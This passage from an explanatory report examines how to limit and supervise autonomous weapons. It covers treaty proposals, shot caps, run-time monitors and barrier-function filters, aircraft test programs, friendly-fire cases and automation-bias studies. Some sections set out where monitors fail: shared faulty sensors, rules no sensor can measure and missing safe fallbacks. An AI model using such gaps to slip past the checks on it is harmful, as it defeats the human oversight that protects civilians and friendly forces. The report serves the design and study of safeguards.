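The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further than either American text. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommended using them only where no civilians are present, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

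"Scale" comes closest to a cap on the number of engagements. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would help with the problem of purpose, since a tank is military wherever it is and a small commercial drone may not be. But the restriction would make the battery's target rule harder to write, because attackers also use commercial drones.

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. In 2023, their expert group agreed in a non-binding report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, but the report set no numerical limits.

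On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The compromise doesn't settle whether the rules will be legally binding. All 128 parties have to agree, and Russian objections over procedure forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings that week. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate outside this framework.

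If states agreed to limit targets, place, time and number of engagements, most of the work would remain, because they would still have to decide how strict each limit should be. A state could accept a limit on duration and then set it at a year. A useful rule would have to include a figure, or at least require each military to choose one and justify it.

### A treaty that puts numbers on failure

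The same convention already contains an example in its Amended Protocol II on landmines, adopted in 1996. A mine is perhaps the simplest weapon that attacks without a further human decision, although the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons. Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over a wide area, where soldiers cannot easily mark or recover them, so the protocol limits how long these mines may remain dangerous.

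It sets two limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. Manufacturers must design the mines so that no more than 10 percent of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, typically because its battery runs down, so that with both features combined, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could survive the first month, but no more than 10 should still work after four months.

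These are probability limits with a stated period, like the δ for the battery. They also show how two safeguards can work together. If self-destruction fails in the full 10 percent of mines allowed, the backup can fail in no more than 1 in 100 of those mines. A mine's battery running down is a good backup because it needs no command and no working computer. The invented battery's permission to fire can expire in the same way, so that it stops firing after 30 minutes unless a person acts.

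The protocol is less strict about remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no maximum failure rate.

There is little evidence on how well such mines perform in war, and the best-known case predates the protocol. American forces scattered more than 100,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. In a 2002 review, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found far more unexploded ones than the Pentagon's tests suggested. An intact mine may have a dead battery, so the count can't be used to determine how many could still have exploded after 120 days, or whether the mines would have met the stricter limit. But the difference between the test results and the contractor's findings is a reason to distrust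 a failure rate based only on range tests.

### Four shots, then a person

The hypothetical battery may launch four interceptors automatically, after which a person must look at what it has hit and renew permission. It can therefore fire at most four wrongful shots before that person looks, whatever the classifier's failure rate.

The cap also makes the daily probability limit (δ, or 1 in 10,000) more informative. If the person who looks after the fourth shot recognizes the error and stops the battery for the day, the average number of wrongful shots per day cannot exceed:

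4 × δ = 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004

Without a cap, the only physical limit would be the magazine of 24 interceptors, and the same calculation would give a ceiling six times as high.

The guarantee lasts only until a person is asked to renew permission. An operator who renews it without checking allows four more shots, and five such renewals would empty the magazine. The counter must also return to four only when a person resets it, because an automatic hourly reset would allow 96 shots a day if the crew kept reloading.

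Even with a cap of four, a faulty battery could still fire at all four helicopters in a group that arrives together. The cap helps more when the crew does not notice a failure for a long time, because the battery might otherwise fire at all 20 aircraft that pass in a day.

A mass attack shows what this protection costs. Suppose 12 drones arrive together and the battery has 60 seconds in which to fire at them. It can launch one interceptor every five seconds, every interceptor destroys its target, and a person needs 20 seconds after the last permitted shot to check and renew. These invented figures give the following results:

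| Shots allowed before renewal | Most wrongful shots before someone looks | Drones destroyed | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Raising the cap from four to eight doubles the number of possible wrongful shots but stops only one more drone, because the second pause uses up most of the remaining time. The best cap depends on the attack. The cap would not help attackers who sent four drones or fewer, but an enemy who learned the number could send four cheap decoys first.

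The previous section assumed that ten people die for each aircraft shot down and each drone that gets through. On that assumption, the four-shot cap leads to 40 more deaths in this attack and prevents 40 in a software failure that would otherwise bring down eight aircraft. If these were the only two events that mattered, the cap would be worth having only if the failure was at least as likely as the attack.

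The base can let fewer drones through without removing the cap. If the battery prompts the person for renewal after its second shot instead of its fourth, the person can check while it launches the next two interceptors. The battery then destroys ten drones and two get through, and it still never fires more than four shots between renewals. The commander could also raise the cap to 12 once air traffic controllers have cleared every crewed aircraft from the area. A person should make that change, because a battery that mistakes helicopters for drones might also wrongly register the area as clear.

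### Can anyone specify a battlefield in advance?

One objection to all these rules is that war is too unpredictable to write them beforehand. Civilians flee along unexpected roads, units lose their way and the enemy changes tactics. The objection is strongest for rules about targets, because a list of permitted types can't correct a classifier that no longer recognizes them. Two Dutch ministers raise the mismatch between training data and the battlefield in a foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report from GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI.

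Limits on place, time and number require much less foresight than limits on targets. The staff can stop the battery from firing outside its zone without predicting which aircraft will enter it, and the four-shot cap applies equally to a transport plane, a flock of birds and a kind of helicopter the designers had never seen. Any firing beyond these limits requires a new decision.

Short permissions also leave less time for conditions to change after a person last checked. If the 20 daily flights are evenly spread, about 0.4 aircraft pass in 30 minutes, on average. At 5 wrongful firings per million passes, the chance of a wrongful firing in that time is about 2 in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a full day. An unexpected evacuation flight would still be in danger if it arrived during those 30 minutes, so the crew needs a way to end the permission early.

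This answer works best for a base, where the defenders know the ground and control much of the air traffic. An attack drone searching a town for military vehicles is a harder case. An area small enough to check for civilians might contain no target, while a larger one could include unchecked streets. The Red Cross would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The more permissive Senate bill would exempt from its advance review supervised systems that defend bases against urgent or mass attacks, unless their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. For those zones, reviewers would have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings, which again depends on the classifier.

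Limits can also be too narrow. If attackers learn that the battery will not intercept anything beyond 3 kilometers, they may release small bombs from 4 kilometers away. The crew must be able to extend the zone quickly, but a larger zone may include a helicopter route that was outside the original one. Whoever extends the zone should check the air traffic again before the battery returns to automatic mode.

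## Enforcing the limits while the system runs

The hypothetical battery may fire only within 3 kilometers of the base, but this limit has no effect unless some component can stop a shot that would break the rule. The developers could instead try to show in advance that the AI will always obey, but its code reveals little about what it has learned, and a small change in the input can greatly change a neural network's output, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025).

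Run-time assurance places a simpler component between the AI and the hardware. Engineers verify this component thoroughly, and it keeps the system within its limits whatever the AI proposes.

### A monitor and a backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats four steps, ten times a second in one of their examples:

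1. The AI, which the engineers do not trust, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the system would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the system within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, the AI's action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is necessary because a system can be certain to break its limits before it has broken them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore call a state safe only if the backup could keep the system within its limits from then on. As long as the monitor lets the system move only from one safe state to another, the AI cannot break the limits, even if its decisions are very wrong.

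Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated machines. They can instead simulate the backup maneuver at each step and check that it ends in a state where the system can remain, such as parked or circling, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the maneuver gets longer. With either method, the AI can act freely only while the backup could still keep the system safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to give the AI more freedom by switching among several backups as conditions change.

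The hypothetical battery's monitor blocks any launch whose predicted point of impact is outside the zone, and its backup is to hold fire.

Engineers do not have to reverify the monitor each time they retrain the AI. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that they still need some confidence in the AI itself. They also advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would be enough, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

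### Braking before the boundary

A vehicle moving at 40 meters per second approaches a boundary it must not cross. Its brakes can slow it by 4 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate:

40² / (2 × 4) = 200 meters

If braking starts half a second after the monitor triggers it, the vehicle travels another 20 meters in that time. The monitor must therefore trigger braking 220 meters before the boundary.

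This figure holds only if the vehicle does not speed up during the half second. If the AI is accelerating at 2 m/s², the vehicle reaches 41 meters per second before the brakes work, and the monitor has to act at about 230 meters. Reduced braking matters more. On wet ground the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 3.2 m/s², which raises the total to 270 meters. A monitor set for dry ground would still act at 220 meters, and the vehicle would cross the boundary at about 18 meters per second.

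The monitor's guarantee therefore depends on its model of the vehicle. Engineers can allow for errors in that model by assuming the weakest plausible brakes and the longest plausible delay, but the monitor will then interrupt the AI 50 meters earlier than necessary on a dry day.

### Slowing down gradually

A Simplex monitor can switch abruptly between the AI's commands and full braking, sometimes back and forth, which wears out machinery. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a quantity, h, that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the linear form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, a filter permits only actions that satisfy this condition:

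dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the condition lets it shrink, and at the limit it must not shrink at all. A system that starts within the limit will therefore stay within it, provided the model is accurate and the system can always carry out a permitted action. The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind.

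For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the boundary minus the stopping distance. With α at 0.5 per second, and leaving out the half-second delay, the filter would allow the following at 40 meters per second:

| Distance to boundary | Margin (h) | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 meters | 100 meters | Accelerating at up to 1 m/s² |
| 280 meters | 80 meters | Holding speed or braking |
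| 240 meters | 40 meters | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 200 meters | 0 | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

A Simplex monitor would not override the AI until 200 meters, and would then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and a larger α would make it intervene later.

A badly chosen h can leave the filter with no permitted action. If the engineers used only the distance to the boundary as h, with α at 0.2 per second, the vehicle would still satisfy the condition at 200 meters. But to keep satisfying it, the vehicle would have to brake at 8 m/s², twice what its brakes can do. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to check for such conflicts beforehand in machines that linear equations describe.

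### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, is a Simplex design with a human pilot in place of the AI. It constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

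In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft was shouting at the student to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It pulled the F-16 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of its developers, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The two F-16 counts are undated and probably stop at different times. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, and that judgment is easiest to defend when the pilot was unconscious. But the Air Force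 Safety Center told Popular Science about two incidents in which unconscious pilots came round during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery.

The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of deaths caused by flying a controllable F-16 into the ground. That figure is a statement of the system's capability, not a count of crashes prevented and missed in service.

The designers of Auto GCAS worried about nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot does not need it. They ranked their requirements as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions, in that order. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one said during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the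 results, the designers decided that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment for a successful recovery, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This design criterion does not show how often nuisance activations happen in service.

The battery's monitor would raise a false alarm each time it blocked a shot at a real drone inside the permitted zone. A crew under attack might bypass the monitor after the first false alarm, so its designers also need to limit how often these occur.

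Auto GCAS had an easier task than most military monitors will have, because the ground stays where the map shows it and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. A monitor that protects aircraft from an air-defense battery has to account for the aircraft's movement, and it has no response that is nearly always safe.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test new flight software. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that four teams had used AI to fly it with a safety pilot aboard. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes later dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.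 The safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

The X-62A confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, as Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. If an experiment goes outside that part, automatic "safety trips" cut off the experimental controller and restore normal F-16 handling. For a hypothetical test of a neural network flying in formation, Hobbs and colleagues added a barrier-function filter to act before the trips and a safety pilot to back them up. They also limited the test to daylight, good weather and airspace with almost no other traffic.

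The dogfights show that a team can test a learned controller in demanding flight without losing an aircraft. They are weak evidence that the AI itself is safe, because conventional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to the same analysis. They also did not test the safety switch in an emergency, because no pilot needed it.

In another series of X-62A flights, a human pilot did challenge a safeguard by deliberately trying to break limits on g-forces, altitude and location (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). The safeguard, software that uses barrier functions, blends the pilot's command with a backup maneuver and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the aircraft within every limit in all 14 test scenarios, which took five flights.

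A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a tougher test than a controller that makes occasional mistakes. But 14 scenarios is a small sample, and a neural network might produce commands that no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a barrier-function filter with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

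### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. General Atomics began flying its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril followed with the YFQ-44A in October, according to DefenseScoop. Neither has a safety pilot aboard to take over.

General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) announced that the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026, using software from Collins Aerospace. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A completed a set of tests with Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched to Anduril's software and repeated them in the same flight. The Air Force makes such swaps possible with a standard architecture that separates mission software from flight-critical systems. According to Army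 Recognition, this lets suppliers change the mission software without touching the certified flight controls.

This separation protects the certified flight controls from faulty mission software, but that software could still fly a stable aircraft out of its assigned area. There is little public documentation of what would prevent this on either jet. A separately verified monitor would be especially useful here because it could enforce the same boundary whichever company's software was running.

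Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on run-time assurance has mainly focused on preventing collisions and keeping the vehicle on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command would take the car into a restricted region or leave too little budget to finish the trip. A weapon needs this kind of check for its zone, time limit and remaining shots.

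### Limits that need no software judgment

Some limits hold even if the AI and the monitor both fail, because they depend on hardware or physics.

| Physical limit | What it caps | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Flight termination | How far a runaway drone or missile flies | What is under the wreckage |
| Fuel | The total distance flown | The direction |
| A timer that disconnects the firing circuit | How long the weapon can fire | What it fires at before then |
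| Magazine size | The number of shots | What the shots hit |

A flight-termination device cuts the engine or breaks the vehicle apart, either on a radio command from a safety officer or automatically when it loses the signal. Like the brakes in the earlier example, it has to act early because the vehicle keeps moving after the device is triggered. Ignoring air resistance, if a drone broke apart while flying level at 100 meters per second, 1,000 meters up, its wreckage would fall for about 14 seconds and land about 1.4 kilometers farther on.

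Fuel gives a looser limit. A drone with 20 minutes of fuel and an airspeed of 40 meters per second can cover 48 kilometers in still air, but a steady tailwind of 10 meters per second would add 12 kilometers. Ground crews can tighten the limit by putting in less fuel, though this leaves less for the mission and the return.

A timer is most reliable if a fault in it disarms the weapon. The battery's firing circuit could stay connected only while a separate timer holds a switch closed, so a dead timer would prevent firing.

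The base could also load four interceptors instead of 24. Then, even if a restart reset the software counter, the launcher would have no fifth interceptor to fire. But the base would have no interceptors ready after the fourth shot until the crew reloaded. A mechanical lock would keep the other 20 ready, but the base would then depend on the lock working.

These limits are crude because they restrict good and bad shots equally.

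### No safe fallback

A monitor needs a safe action to switch to. A ground vehicle can stop, and an airplane can circle in clear airspace. An interceptor in flight can do neither for long. If it needs three seconds to turn away from a helicopter, a warning two seconds before impact comes too late. The battery's monitor therefore has to make most of its checks before launch, while the battery can still hold fire.

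Holding fire may let an armed drone through, so the base also needs other protection, such as shelters or a second weapon operated by a crew.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary. One modular design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft might avoid the ground but cross the boundary. That makes sense with a pilot aboard, but a commander might prefer that an armed drone near a border crash in an empty field rather than fly into another country. The designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, because there will be no time to consult an operator.

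### A shared bad sensor

A monitor that works as designed can still fail to enforce a limit if it relies on the same wrong measurement as the AI. In the braking example, a position sensor might show the boundary 30 meters farther away than it is. The monitor would act when its reading was 220 meters, but the true distance would be 190. After the half-second delay, the vehicle would have 170 meters left to brake and would cross the boundary at about 15 meters per second.

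Engineers can have the monitor check that each sensor is still sending data and that the readings are physically plausible. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if it detects a fault in a system it depends on. Otherwise, an aircraft with a broken navigation unit might roll upside down and pull toward the ground. It is reasonable for a monitor to switch off when an alert pilot is flying, but on an uncrewed system this would leave the AI unsupervised. The battery should therefore hold fire when its monitor loses reliable data.

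These checks catch readings that are missing or absurd. They may miss a plausible but wrong reading, such as a radar placing every target 300 meters too close. A second sensor of a different type could reveal the error, although testers would still have to find out how often both sensors fail together.

### Rules about things the monitor cannot measure

A barrier function needs a number that a computer can calculate from sensor data, and no such number shows whether a person is a civilian. The designers could give the monitor its own classifier to estimate this, but they would then rely on another neural network that they cannot fully verify.

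This greatly reduces what a monitor can achieve for the battery. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly selects an aircraft on 1 pass in 1,000, when the limit is 5 per million. If a quarter of the wrongful shots would land outside the permitted zone, a monitor that enforced the zone perfectly would reduce the rate from 1,000 per million to 750, which is still 150 times the limit.

The monitor could also check for friendly aircraft, because most military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal. It could block any shot at an aircraft that gives the correct answer. This would protect a friendly helicopter that the classifier had mistaken for a drone, unless the helicopter's transponder was broken or switched off. Civilians on the ground carry no transponder, so the base has to protect them in other ways, such as clearing the area beforehand or having a person approve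 each shot. Human approval works only if that person has enough time and information to notice a mistake.

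## Decisions too fast for a person to check

Before anyone builds the hypothetical battery, its designers can calculate how much time a person will have to check each target.

### Calculating the intervention window

Suppose the radar detects a drone 5 kilometers away, flying toward the base at 50 meters per second. The interceptors cannot hit anything closer than 1 kilometer, so the drone can fly 4 kilometers before it is too late to intercept it. That takes 80 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to classify the drone, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it. The crew gets what remains:

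W = (detection range − minimum range) / speed − classification time − flight time

W = (5,000 − 1,000) / 50 − 10 − 10 = 60 seconds

This assumes the commander has extended the firing zone from 3 kilometers to 4. Otherwise, an interceptor launched right after classification would hit the drone outside the zone.

If an operator needs 15 seconds to check a target, one drone is easy to handle. If 12 arrive together, the operator can decide on only four in time. Three operators could decide on all 12, but the launcher could fire only ten interceptors in time, because it has to wait 15 seconds for the first decision and can then fire only once every five seconds.

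Faster targets shrink the window quickly:

| Speed | Time to reach 1 km | Intervention window | Decisions by one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 80 s | 60 s | 4 |
| 100 m/s | 40 s | 20 s | 1 |
| 150 m/s | 27 s | 7 s | 0 |
| 200 m/s | 20 s | 0 | 0 |
| 250 m/s | 16 s | None | 0 |

If the target is moving at 250 meters per second, even automatic fire comes four seconds too late, so removing the person does not help. Automatic fire would work only if the radar detected the target at 6 kilometers, and giving an operator 15 seconds would require detection at 9.75 kilometers.

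Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, used a similar method at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They divided the time an incoming threat allows among the steps of air defense, then simulated human decisions under low stress, AI assistance under moderate stress and full automation under high stress. They left the timing of human decisions in air defense for future work. That timing is also the least certain number in the battery's calculation, since a tired operator might need much longer than 15 seconds.

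In automatic mode, the battery fires as soon as it has classified a target, and a supervisor can intervene only by diverting the interceptor in flight. If the interceptor needs three seconds to turn away, the supervisor has seven seconds to notice a mistake and act. The software causes much of this time pressure by firing at the first opportunity. Against a single slow drone, it could show the crew its choice, wait up to a minute and still intercept.

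### When time runs out

Designers have to decide what the battery does with a target that nobody has checked in time. It could hold fire, fire, or hand the decision to a person.

Holding fire in the 12-drone attack lets eight drones through. Firing could stop them, but it could also bring down a helicopter the operator had not yet checked. The battery also cannot wait until the last second to fire at all the unchecked targets, because it launches only one interceptor every five seconds. Even without the four-shot cap, it would have to start firing within five seconds to launch all 12 interceptors in time, and the operator would not have finished the first check by then. In a mass attack, a default of firing is therefore almost the same as automatic mode.

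Handing the decision to a person works only if that person is free, is already following the situation and has enough time left to decide. Otherwise, the handover has the same effect as holding fire.

The choice between firing and holding depends on the probability that the target is hostile, p, and on two losses. L_wrong is the loss from a wrongful shot, and L_miss is the loss from letting an attacker through. If the battery fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_wrong. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × L_miss. Firing is better when the first is smaller, which gives:

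p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

If both mistakes kill ten people, as in the earlier examples, p must exceed 0.5. If a wrongful shot is 20 times as bad as a miss, p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.95. A second weapon that stopped half the drones the battery missed would halve L_miss and raise the threshold to about 0.98.

The value of p depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how many friendly aircraft are around. Suppose the software recognizes every drone and mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. If 4,000 aircraft pass for every drone, it will flag the drone and about four aircraft, so the chance that a flagged object is hostile is one in five. During an attack by 12 drones with one aircraft nearby, the same software gives a p above 0.999. The rule that the battery may fire only during a declared attack is therefore very useful, and it is dangerous for the duty officer to forget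 to end the alert.

Even during an attack, p can be lower than the crew believes. If a faulty update made every helicopter look like a drone, 12 drones and one helicopter would give a p of 12/13, or about 0.92. That is below the 0.95 threshold, but the crew couldn't tell from their screen.

Defense against incoming fire and attacks on chosen targets need different defaults because the harms from waiting and from firing wrongly differ. A rocket heading for a barracks will land within seconds, and nobody is aboard it. If the sensors can reliably recognize its speed and path, firing is a sensible default. A force that has chosen to attack a parked truck can usually wait, and may learn in the meantime that the truck is carrying civilians. If waiting does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful strike, the probability that the truck is a valid target must exceed about 0.99 to justify firing, so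 the default should be to hold fire.

This distinction fails when the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for incoming fire, as American Patriot batteries did twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In 2003 its job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

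On March 22, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Royal Air Force inquiry, reported in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have.

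The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic.

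The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew followed existing procedures and that American investigators found no negligence. The British inquiry concluded that the rules of engagement were too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

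On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its air-defense headquarters, which made the same mistake. In a third incident, on March 25, a US F-16 fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board found that the largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

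It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also called for repairs to the friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry added recommendations for an identification check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

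The Patriot crew had one minute, the same as in the battery example. More time would have helped only if the procedures had required the crew to use it.

### Recent friendly fire

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles, about a minute apart, at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles during a Houthi attack. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's friend-or-foe system and the data link for sharing aircraft positions had both been failing. After the first report that something was wrong, the officer on watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

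Human judgment did not prevent this shootdown. Investigators said the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The watch crew did not know the identification system was faulty. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis, the ship's combat system, and has started 15 training initiatives.

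Three cases from 2026 are less well understood:

- **Texas, February:** a US military laser shot down a small drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection, as officials confirmed in The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026).
- **Kuwait, March:** CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of the F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defenses during an Iranian attack. Janes later described the claim that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three as uncorroborated.
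- **Strait of Hormuz, December:** an American F-16 pilot ejected after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports this preliminary finding and says drone and missile threats had preceded the incident.

There is no public finding on whether automation contributed to any of the three, but the Texas case exposes a gap in the battery's rule that it may fire only at drones. Even a perfect classifier would identify a friendly drone as a drone, and the rule would permit the battery to fire at it.

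### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

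*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on the subject to use a military scenario, surveyed 9,000 civilian adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more trusting of an algorithm, though the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

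Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey of the public. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public.

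Military education may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, so they may have differed from the public in other ways. They were not experienced air-defense operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias (undue deference to the AI) more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. Time pressure also harmed participants' unaided work, and this decline was less evident when they had AI assistance. An air-defense crew under time pressure could likewise do better on average with AI advice but make worse mistakes when the advice is wrong.

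As software becomes more accurate, its remaining errors may also become harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At the error rate assumed earlier for the battery's classifier, a person who was the only other safeguard would have to catch 199 of every 200 mistakes, and none of these experiments shows people performing that well.

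### A minimum time to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exempt defenses against incoming munitions, such as systems that protect tanks from rockets. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary.

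The group bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and extra time kept helping up to about seven seconds. These studies support a pause of several seconds, but steering a car differs from identifying an aircraft on a radar screen.

The case for keeping the pause below ten seconds is weaker because it relies on research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to identify friendly forces. Those delays left outdated information on the screen, whereas the screen keeps updating during the pause.

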